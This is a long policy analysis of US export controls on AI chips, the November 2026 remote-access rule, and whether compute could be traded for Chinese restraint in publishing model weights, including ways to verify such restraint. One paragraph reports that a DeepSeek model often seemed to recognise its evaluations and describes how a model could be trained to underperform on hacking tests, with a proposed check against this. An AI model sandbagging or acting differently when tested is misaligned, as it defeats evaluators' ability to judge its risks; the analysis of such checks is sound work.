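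Under the licences, an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A condition on how the buyer publishes its models would be new, but Washington could add it to the existing licences.

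### Why Beijing held back from the H20 and the H200

Beijing did not welcome the H20 sales that Washington allowed again in July 2025, during the rare-earth talks. Within weeks, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security back doors in the chip, and officials were urging Chinese firms to avoid it. Nvidia denied building any back doors. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had not helped by saying on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. A government that wants to end its dependence on American chips would reasonably be wary of buying more on those terms.

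President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, with a quarter of the proceeds to go to the American government. Beijing was again cautious, and officials reportedly told companies to buy the chip only when they had to. In late January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, which would be enough for forty clusters of the size used in the calculation above. But ten months later, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained about how few orders had come.

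Weak Chinese demand for the H200 before November 2026 is poor evidence that China doesn't want American chips. Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, and until that month Chinese developers could rent them abroad without asking Beijing for an import permit or finding the electricity to run them. The same companies might buy differently once renting became difficult. The American conditions may also have put some buyers off.

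Besides licensing particular chips, Washington has suspended an export control as part of a trade deal. In November 2025 it suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced that October and agreed to issue general export licences for gallium, germanium and other materials. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A compute concession could also have an end date, so that Washington could let it lapse without having to prove a breach.

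### Memory and machines for Chinese chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Without it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Huawei needs HBM for its Ascend chips, and the leading manufacturers are South Korean and American. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the United States added controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and extended its jurisdiction over goods made in other countries.

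Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives two aims for those controls: to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. Selling H200s compromises the first aim, while selling HBM would compromise both, because every stack would go into a Chinese processor that competes with Nvidia's. HBM is attractive to Beijing for the same reason. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted the HBM controls relaxed as part of a trade deal. That same month, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20.

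Chipmaking machines would be an even bigger concession. They could ease the limit on production capacity that DeepSeek's founder complained of in May, though a factory needs years to install them and reach a good yield. The machines would then produce chips for a decade or more. Washington could hurt production by cutting off spare parts and service engineers, but Chinese firms would have had years to learn to do without them. It would make little sense to give China such a lasting benefit in exchange for a promise that Beijing could quickly withdraw.

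### The rule of 19 November 2026

Access to rented chips is the easiest offer for the United States to withdraw, and until recently Chinese companies mostly didn't need Washington's permission to rent them. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the customer received no chip, software or technology. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military uses, but it did not require a licence for all such training (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world require a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A Chinese developer therefore couldn't freely own advanced chips in Malaysia, but it could still rent them from a company that owned them.

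BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore.

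The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or H200s, or 330 B200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low and points out that a Biden-era rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Under the same assumptions as before, a training run the size of China's largest would take just over two years on 760 H200s, though eight-bit arithmetic could cut that to a little over one. A developer could still use them to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of customers.

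A data centre operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings if the sites work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. BIS counts other sites separately. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, while chips running a model for customers can work in small groups far apart. The rule therefore leaves more room for running Chinese models abroad than for training them.

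*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, says the text leaves open whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. On the second reading, a data centre that rents 500 H200s to Moonshot could need a licence before renting 300 to another Chinese customer.

The rule also covers indirect access and chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Thai company rents the chips and trains a model for Alibaba, Alibaba counts as the user. An operator that bought its chips legally for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba needs a licence for the change of use. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't tell them, they must resolve that warning sign before shipping.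 The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, provided the companies report them to BIS. This may help online shops and social networks, but not companies that train language models.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. American companies are exempt from this part if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the limit on serving Chinese customers, so an American cloud company could fill a Singapore data centre with B200s under the exemption but would still need a licence to rent 400 of them to Moonshot.

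The new control applies to hardware sent or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover chips inside the United States. It would be odd if the control forced Moonshot to leave Indonesia but let it use chips in Virginia. But if Washington wanted to sell China access to compute, its own territory would be the obvious place to host the chips, because it could order them switched off without a foreign government's help.

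### The February deadline

Data centres that gave Chinese companies more than the permitted amount before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. VOA reports that BIS issued guidance on 1 December that gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, and that BIS promised to review requests case by case. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then and that a pending application isn't enough.

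Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", but the text doesn't identify the law they would be breaking in the meantime. WilmerHale notes that the rule also doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would lift, and doubts whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, Chinese companies could go back to renting computing power freely, and Washington would have much less to offer China.

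For now, though, the rule has made a compute concession easier to arrange. Washington can approve a licence for a particular data centre and customer, limit it to a year and attach conditions, all without a new law or regulation. That would let it grant remote access in stages. The rule is also open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could raise the threshold.

Trading away the rule may also be politically convenient, because Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, runs the Treasury, which helped write it. In a press release, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the administration was divided. There is no public evidence that Bessent has offered to trade the rule away, and its stated purpose is to close a gap in the existing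 controls.

### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times in late November, gives the best account of how much the developers depend on foreign chips. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on, mostly from providers outside China. A person who knows its operations said that if Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China couldn't replace what it lost. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027.

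That is an anonymous estimate of the worst case. Moonshot may get some licences, and it can still rent small amounts of computing power without them. But its behaviour is consistent with the estimate. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for computing power in Europe. The limit on Chinese customers also applies in Europe, so Moonshot won't be able to use a big training cluster there. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which is probably not its first choice.

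Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. It later hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but one of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model with 750 billion weights. The company says it performs like a model three or four times as large. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing chips, at least for one release.

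Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, many of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems for its Ascend chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year because it will show whether those systems can sustain a long training run without breaking down.

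### The campaign against distillation

GLM-5.5 was already running late when the rule took effect, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. One source in The Business Times partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. These are the companies' own findings about their rivals, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

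Two hundred million exchanges would be a small part of the text needed to train a large model from scratch. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would total a trillion tokens, and a flagship model may need tens of trillions. They would be far more useful in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to do particular tasks well, because worked solutions from a stronger model are expensive to get any other way. For this reason, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards will slow Chinese companies' intermediate releases first, and that limits on rented compute will do more damage to the big training runs behind new flagships.

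The safeguards also have gaps. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If so, Moonshot has lost its preferred sources but can still distill other American models.

Washington can't easily include these safeguards in a bargain, because the companies run them to protect their products and would presumably keep them whatever the two governments agreed. A compute concession would therefore remove only part of the delay. Even with all the chips it wanted in February, Z.ai could still be short of good training data.

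### The companies' interest and the government's

One reading of these events is that American chips are a weak incentive for China. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, was slow to let in the H200 and wants its developers to use Huawei's processors. Each American restriction gives Huawei more customers, whose engineers find and fix the faults in its software. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign controls in the long term. A Chinese official focused on the long term might see an American offer of chips as an attempt to interrupt that shift.

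On the other reading, compute is so scarce that developers would give up a lot to get it. Moonshot can't train Kimi K4 on chips that Huawei has promised for 2029, and it is about to sell shares to investors who will want to know when the model is coming. The evidence for this reading is stronger for remote access than for chip sales, because Moonshot was paying for remote access until the rule interfered.

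Both readings can be true, because the companies want to train their next models while the government wants an industry that no foreign power can hold back. Remote access helps the companies without filling Chinese data centres with Nvidia hardware, so Beijing may object to it less than to H200 imports. But it may also object more, because Washington could end the access in the middle of a training run. Beijing let companies rent computing power abroad while it was discouraging imports, which suggests that it can tolerate remote access.

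Another problem is that the companies that give up the most may not benefit the most. ByteDance, whose best models are already closed, could buy H200s under a deal and give up nothing. DeepSeek would give up a lot, and it may gain less from rented Nvidia chips than Moonshot would because it already works closely with Huawei. Beijing could order DeepSeek to accept this, or Washington could reserve licences for companies that had actually held back a model. Otherwise the chips would go to whoever could afford them.

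### More compute would improve the models in question

Offering compute in exchange for restraint is awkward because compute strengthens the models whose release Washington wants to limit. Kimi K4, for example, would come out in January 2027 at Moonshot's usual pace, but perhaps not until July without overseas compute. If Washington restored the compute and Moonshot promised to wait six months after launch before publishing the weights, the public would get them in July, the same month it might have got them without a deal.

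Moonshot would benefit greatly from this, because it could sell access to K4 for six months and start on its next model early. The United States would get a six-month head start for defenders, which has some value, but it would give up about half a year of its lead over Moonshot. On these dates, a short delay is too small a concession to justify providing training compute.

Washington would get more from a capability threshold, which would bar Moonshot from ever publishing K4's weights if the model was too dangerous. But the extra compute would make K4 more likely to cross that threshold. Servers in China would then hold the weights of a larger number of dangerous models, which thieves could steal or Beijing could release if the deal collapsed. The promise would also have to hold after Washington ended the rentals, because K4 would still exist.

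Washington could reduce the problem by offering chips that are better for running models than for training them. Z.ai and Moonshot have both had too few chips to serve all their customers. H20s would let them do more of the hosting themselves, which would make closed release easier to accept. They would also add much less training capacity than H200s would.

The distinction between training a model and running it isn't clean, however. Developers now do a good part of their post-training by having a model attempt a problem thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that work. Most of that computing goes into running the model, which the H20 does well, but Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid that chip.

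## How restraint could be checked

If China promised that Moonshot and its competitors would stop publishing weights, the United States could check compliance with very little effort. Developers publish models so that people will use them, so an official who watched Hugging Face and a few similar sites would know about a forbidden release within hours.

This is of limited use to Washington, because a government that wanted to cheat wouldn't let Moonshot upload its flagship model under the company's own name. Most of the promises China could make also depend on facts that outsiders can't see, such as how a model performed in a test or who has a copy of it.

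### What outsiders would need to know

| Promise | What Washington would have to establish | What it could see without Chinese help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Whether the developer ran serious tests | A test report, if the developer publishes one |
| Delay | When the delay began, and whether the published weights are that old | The dates of the launch and the upload |
| Removal of dangerous skills | Whether a little training restores them | Nearly everything, but only after publication |
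| Capability threshold | How an unreleased model scores | Very little, unless the developer already sells access |
| Closed release | Whether any copy has left the company | Public uploads, but not private deliveries |
| Full ban | Whether a new upload comes from China | The upload, but often not who made it |

It is easy to check whether large models from known companies comply with a full ban. It is harder to check the thousands of small adaptations that people upload, often from accounts that give no real name or country. Washington could reasonably ignore most of these adaptations, but it would then be enforcing a narrower ban than the written one.

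If Chinese companies promise to test their models, they also need to commit to publishing or sharing the results. DeepSeek was already running internal tests for "frontier risks" in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, but Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the companies tested the rest and kept the results private or didn't test them at all.

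Both sides would have to agree on when a delay starts, and even a public launch may not settle the date. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and the official version on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Under a six-month delay, DeepSeek could have published the weights on 24 October if the delay began with the preview, but not until 13 February 2027 if it began with the official version. A company could also release a rough preview just to start the delay sooner, then replace it with a better model.

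Giving every weight file its own six-month delay would close that loophole. Outsiders could ask the hosted model a few thousand fixed questions on launch day, save the answers, and compare them with the published file's answers to the same questions. Large differences would suggest that the file was newer than the company claimed. Small differences would be weak evidence, because models answer with some randomness and online services add filters.

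### A model declared to be below the threshold

An American agency and a Chinese developer have already disagreed about a model's capabilities. DeepSeek described V4 Pro in its own materials as about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but tests by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found it only as capable as the older GPT-5, according to Digital Today. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

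DeepSeek gave the higher rating, as expected of a company selling a model. But if it could publish only models below a capability threshold, it would want a low score. American officials could be tempted to find a high one, because American companies would not have to compete with free versions of models above the threshold. Either side could shift the score without lying, because it depends on the tools and the number of attempts the model gets.

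The two sides would also have to agree on which abilities to measure. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the news site it-daily, the August version of V4 Pro had mixed results on general benchmarks but was impressive at finding security flaws. Such a model could fall below a threshold based on an overall score.

Some models may also behave differently when tested. According to The Straits Times, Fangcun AI cautioned that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise its evaluations. Fangcun was testing the model's behaviour, not its skill, but a developer could train a model to do badly on anything that looks like a hacking test. Testers with the weights could check for this by training the model a little on hacking and seeing whether its score rises more than so little training would explain.

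If China falsely declared a model safe and published it, independent testers could probably expose this within weeks, but too late to recall the file. The useful test is therefore the one before publication, when only the developer has the model.

DeepSeek's December policy relies on a standard that outsiders can't check. If a model matches the world's best in some area of risk, DeepSeek may publish it only with an "internally documented" safety margin. Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm and records how uncertain it is. An ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's own teams oversees the process. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), the committee must approve open releases at the policy's two higher levels and can invite outside experts when necessary.

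DeepSeek promises that each release will come with a summary of its test results and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders could read those reasons and test the weights themselves, but they couldn't see how large a margin DeepSeek thought it had, or whether the committee had argued about it. According to Actualno, the company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. They also draw on a published framework by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which outsiders can compare them with.

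Even the text of the policy is hard to find. DeepSeek posted it on the evening of 3 December, and it had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies readers had saved. DeepSeek may still hold to the policy, but Washington could hardly trade computing power for a promise that the company can take offline overnight, so both governments would need to hold an agreed text.

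### Anonymous leaks

Suppose Moonshot promises to keep Kimi K4 closed, and a file with that name appears on a file-sharing network. If Moonshot sells access to K4, outsiders could soon tell whether the file was genuine by comparing its answers with those of the hosted model. They would have much more trouble finding out how the file got there, because it would look the same whether a thief, an angry employee or a government official had posted it.

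The circumstances of a leak might indicate whether it was deliberate. A deliberate release would be more likely to come with complete documentation, and Chinese chipmakers might have software ready for it on the same day. A company whose model had been stolen would presumably question its staff and tighten security, and the police might arrest someone. But a government could stage an investigation, and a real victim might keep quiet out of embarrassment. Three leaks from the same company in a year would be hard to dismiss as bad luck, though a single leak might never be explained.

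Negotiators could avoid arguing about intent by making China answerable for every leaked Chinese model. This rule would give Beijing a good reason to insist on better security, which DeepSeek's policy already promises. But it would also put China in breach if Russian hackers or an American teenager stole K4. Beijing would probably want an exception for theft, which would bring back the argument about intent.

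### Affiliates abroad and private copies

A release through a foreign affiliate leaves more evidence. If an unknown start-up in Singapore published a surprisingly good model, investigators could look up its owners and directors. Chip exporters can already use software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such checks as moderately effective, and the same search could help identify a model's real developer.

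The agreement could also copy the November chip rule and apply to companies based on where their ultimate parent has its headquarters. That would cover a subsidiary of Alibaba, but not engineers who left Alibaba and started their own company using what they remembered.

The model itself might provide evidence too. If one weight file is an adapted copy of another, comparing the weights will often show it. But that requires both files, and China would be withholding the suspected original. If the start-up had instead distilled the Chinese model, the two models' answers would only resemble each other, which is weak evidence. Moonshot and American officials are already in a dispute of this kind over Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

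Private transfers would be the hardest to detect. Moonshot could send K4 to a telecoms company in the Gulf over an encrypted connection without leaving any public trace. The customer might mention it in a press release, but otherwise Washington would depend on spies and insiders. Beijing might have better information, because the draft export catalogue would require a licence for many such deliveries. It could give Washington a list of the licences, but would leave out any transfer it wanted to hide.

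American clouds that host Chinese models would be easier to check, because Amazon and Microsoft know which weights they have received and could tell the U.S. government.

### A weakened model that others improve

Alibaba and Tencent have recently released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to Actualno. Outsiders can examine this kind of restraint more closely than any other, because they can download the model, train it for an agreed amount of computing time and measure how much of its hacking ability returns.

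A dispute would arise if someone used more computing power than the agreed test allowed. Suppose the testers stop after 1,000 chip-hours with the model still harmless, and a group in Brazil then restores the missing skill with 5,000. The group could instead distill the skill from the full version, which the developer still sells online. In either case, the developer would have kept its promise, but people could still download a dangerous model.

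No one could supervise everyone who might retrain a published model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Retraining a published model might take no more than that. The practical check is therefore to test the model's weights before release, with a training allowance large enough to allow for better methods in later years.

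### What Washington would stop seeing

Restraint would also make Chinese progress harder for American officials to follow. When DeepSeek publishes a model, CAISI can run it on its own machines as often as it likes. It can remove the refusals, train the model to find out how dangerous it could become, and see from the files how DeepSeek built it. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outside researchers have more opportunity to scrutinise open-weight models than closed ones.

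Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, see this transparency as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on open models, because neither would have to trust the other blindly. Their argument works well for safety standards for published models, but less well for a promise to withhold models, because withholding them would take away the files that make checking easy.

If a Chinese company sold access to a model without publishing the weights, CAISI could still buy an account to test the model. But it would have to send its questions to Chinese servers, where the developer could read them. The company could also secretly change the model between tests. CAISI could not test a model that the company used only internally. Washington might then base its chip policy on the belief that China was a year behind when the gap was three months.

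Closed release would help Chinese companies detect misuse, but Washington would learn what they found only if they or Beijing shared it. When Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An agreement could require Chinese companies to report similarly serious cases to both governments.

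It is also hard to prove that a company has held anything back. If a deal had been in force in November 2026, Z.ai could have claimed that it delayed GLM-5.5 out of restraint, when the cause was shortages, and asked for its reward. Washington would want to test a withheld model before rewarding the company. Beijing would probably then ask to test unreleased American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have a lot to lose from that.

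### Which proposed methods bear on release?

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify AI agreements, but mostly for limits on training or research. Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce a halt to the development of more capable AI. Several of them, such as monitoring chip factories, would not help Washington learn whether Moonshot was about to release a model's weights. Methods that involve testing models or talking to the people who build them are more useful here.

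Joint testing is the most important check, since a threshold can't work without it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that testers must get the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. They think the science of such tests is at an early stage, so better security alone would not make the results reliable.

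If a developer publishes a model after testing, the testers can easily check that it is the one they tested. They compute a digital fingerprint of the weight file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file later posted on Hugging Face. A withheld model is never posted, so the testers would need other proof that they had tested the company's real model and not a weaker substitute.

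Protecting secrets is harder. The developer won't want to hand over unpublished weights, and the testers won't want to reveal their questions about pathogens. Some Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area that allows only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, but note that physical access can often replace advanced technology. For instance, testers from both countries could work in the same room on a computer with no network connection.

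Chinese companies are already inviting outside testers. DeepSeek paid a fee that didn't depend on the outcome for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and it could not revise or veto the findings. Tencent brought in Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice to examine its Hy4 model, and Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

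These arrangements are useful precedents, and Alice's involvement suggests that a foreign tester is possible. But Concordia AI published its assessment in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model. Under a threshold, testers would have to finish before a model's release, and they would need the power to delay a planned release.

Resident inspectors could help check restraint. Scher points out that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An inspector at Moonshot could confirm that a withheld model existed and that it was tested honestly. The inspector could do little to prevent a leak, because one person with access could leak the model in a few hours.

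Beijing also seems very unlikely to let American inspectors into its best AI companies, as does OpenAI to welcome Chinese ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of any facility in any other member state, but no member has ever done so. Beijing would more readily accept a Chinese inspector who sent reports to both governments, though Washington would trust those reports less.

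Whistleblowers could provide evidence of intent, which is what outsiders most lack. An employee may know that a manager ordered a leak or that somebody faked a test. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

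An engineer in China who took American money to report on Moonshot would be in danger, because he would look like a spy and officials there have already discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Scher's idea of regular signed statements might be more acceptable. Five or more employees from different departments would each confirm that the company was following the rules, so to cheat, the company would have to persuade several people to lie.

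Intelligence agencies would watch Chinese developers with or without an agreement. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have accepted this kind of monitoring and forbidden the parties to interfere with it. An intercepted order to leak a model would be very strong evidence, but Washington might not be able to show it to anyone without revealing its source. For everyday checking, Washington would learn more from monitoring upload sites and hacker forums.

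Monitoring large training runs has the least to do with release, because China would not have promised to train less. Washington could still learn from it that a new flagship model was coming and, if a promised delay ran from the end of training, use it to help establish that date. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Software has identified AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their activity.

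If Moonshot trained K4 on rented chips in Malaysia, the data centre's operator could say roughly when the main run had ended. If it trained K4 on Huawei chips in China, Washington would probably have to take Moonshot's word for it. In either case, Moonshot could continue with post-training somewhere else. Meters built into the chips might eventually give better evidence, but they would come much too late for an agreement about the next few models. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use.

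### Checking the American side

China could more easily check whether it was getting what Washington had promised. BIS publishes changes to its licensing policy, and a Chinese buyer would soon hear from its supplier whether BIS had granted a licence. The buyer could count the chips on arrival and test their speed, and a company renting chips remotely would know whether it had access to them.

It would be harder to tell whether Washington was carrying out the policy in good faith. Officials could leave applications unanswered for months, or privately advise a data centre in Thailand not to serve Alibaba. Beijing might see a long delay as a broken promise even if the cause was a staff shortage. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they think even the $450 million requested for it in 2027 would not be enough. Export filings, which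 would show what companies had shipped, are confidential, but BIS could give Beijing regular totals for applications, approvals and deliveries without naming the companies.

Washington would also have to check what happened to the chips. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. After shipping the real servers, the men allegedly put replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in a data centre to fool inspectors. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

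Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known locations. Because a signal can't travel faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. This would help Washington check that chips licensed for Moonshot stayed in Moonshot's data centre, but it wouldn't show whether Moonshot was using them to train a model or to serve customers. Washington would struggle to enforce a licence that allowed Moonshot only to serve customers. It could more easily enforce a licence that Moonshot would lose for publishing a forbidden model, at least when the company published under its own name.

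Rented chips would be easier to track, since the operator has records of how much capacity it has given each customer. An auditor could compare those records with the licence. Avellar and Grunewald think such audits would be moderately effective and possible within about a year, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. Operators abroad may also be reluctant to show an American auditor what their customers are renting.

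## Whether a price and an order of steps exist

Checking compliance is worthwhile only if both governments would be better off with a deal. Nobody has measured what restraint or computing power is worth to either of them, so the calculation below uses invented numbers. It shows which facts would rule out a deal, but it can't predict whether one will happen.

### The range of acceptable prices

Suppose that under restraint China loses V in revenue, adoption and influence, and the United States gains G. If Washington made the full compute concession, meaning everything it could conceivably offer, China would gain B and the United States would lose L. Washington can grant any share x of that concession, from 0 to 1.

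China is no worse off if xB is at least V, so it needs a share of at least V/B. The United States is no worse off if xL is at most G, so it will give a share of at most G/L. A deal therefore needs an x between V/B and G/L, and x can't exceed 1 because at 1 the United States is already giving everything it can.

With V = 10, G = 12, B = 15 and L = 11, the smallest share China would accept is 10/15, or 0.67. The American maximum is 12/11, or 1.09, but x can't exceed 1, so both sides would accept any share from 0.67 to 1. At 0.8, China gives up 10 through restraint and gets compute worth 12, while the United States gives up 8.8 and gains 12.

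China's minimum and the American maximum each depend only on that country's own values, so the calculation doesn't require comparing a Chinese point with an American one. The table shows how far each value can change, with the other three held fixed, before a deal becomes impossible.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | No deal if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V, China's cost of restraint | 10 | Above 15 |
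| G, the American gain from restraint | 12 | Below 7.3 |
| B, China's gain from the full concession | 15 | Below 10 |
| L, the American cost of the full concession | 11 | Above 18 |

If the concession is chip sales, B is the most doubtful of the four. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that Chinese authorities had not allowed domestic AI companies to buy the advanced chips Washington had approved for them. If Beijing values chip licences at less than 10, no number of licences will secure this restraint, however much the United States would gain from it. Rented computing power may be worth more, since Chinese developers were already paying for it.

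V also depends partly on the concession. Cheung and Wang put 2025 AI spending at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and under $40 billion in total for their Chinese counterparts. China makes up for some of this gap by publishing models that developers around the world then improve. With more chips, it would need that help less. If the full concession reduced V by 3, China would accept any x for which 15x is at least 10 − 3x, and the smallest x it would accept would fall from 0.67 to 0.56. The real effect is probably smaller, because no plausible concession would close the spending gap and the Chinese companies have other reasons to publish.

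### Restraint that China might have chosen anyway

Washington gains nothing by trading computing power for restraint that China would have shown anyway. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China would have held its models back without a deal, and that Beijing is as unsure about this as Washington. China then loses only 7 on average by promising restraint, because in three cases out of ten it gives up nothing extra. The American gain falls from 12 to 8.4 for the same reason. China's minimum price becomes 7/15, or 0.47, and the American maximum becomes 8.4/11, or 0.76. The price falls, but a deal is still possible because the American maximum is above China's minimum.

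This result changes if Beijing already knows whether it will restrain its developers without a deal. A government that plans to do so would accept any payment, while one that doesn't would still need 0.67. Washington can't tell which it is dealing with, so it will pay at most 0.76, and only prices between 0.67 and 0.76 would work in both cases. Once the chance of restraint without a deal rises above 39%, the American maximum drops below 0.67, and only a government that would have restrained its developers anyway would accept it.

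It matters a lot how likely China is to restrict its open-weight models without getting American computing power in return, and the evidence is mixed. Jamison reads the reports of July 2026 as a sign that China's leaders have decided to guard their best AI, which would make such restraint likely. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they have not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In his conference speech, Xi called for openness first and "security and controllability" second. Under China's rules for generative AI, the state is to give development and security equal emphasis.

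The October draft of the export catalogue also gives mixed evidence. In explaining it, the Ministry of Commerce said that tools for generating malicious code could threaten humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). This is very close to the American worry. The draft would also require export licences for AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. But the automatic licences for open-sourcing apparently apply to that technology too, and the ministry promises members of the Shanghai AI organisation even easier access to Chinese technology. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) both warns of "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation" and praises "immediate approval upon filing" for open releases.

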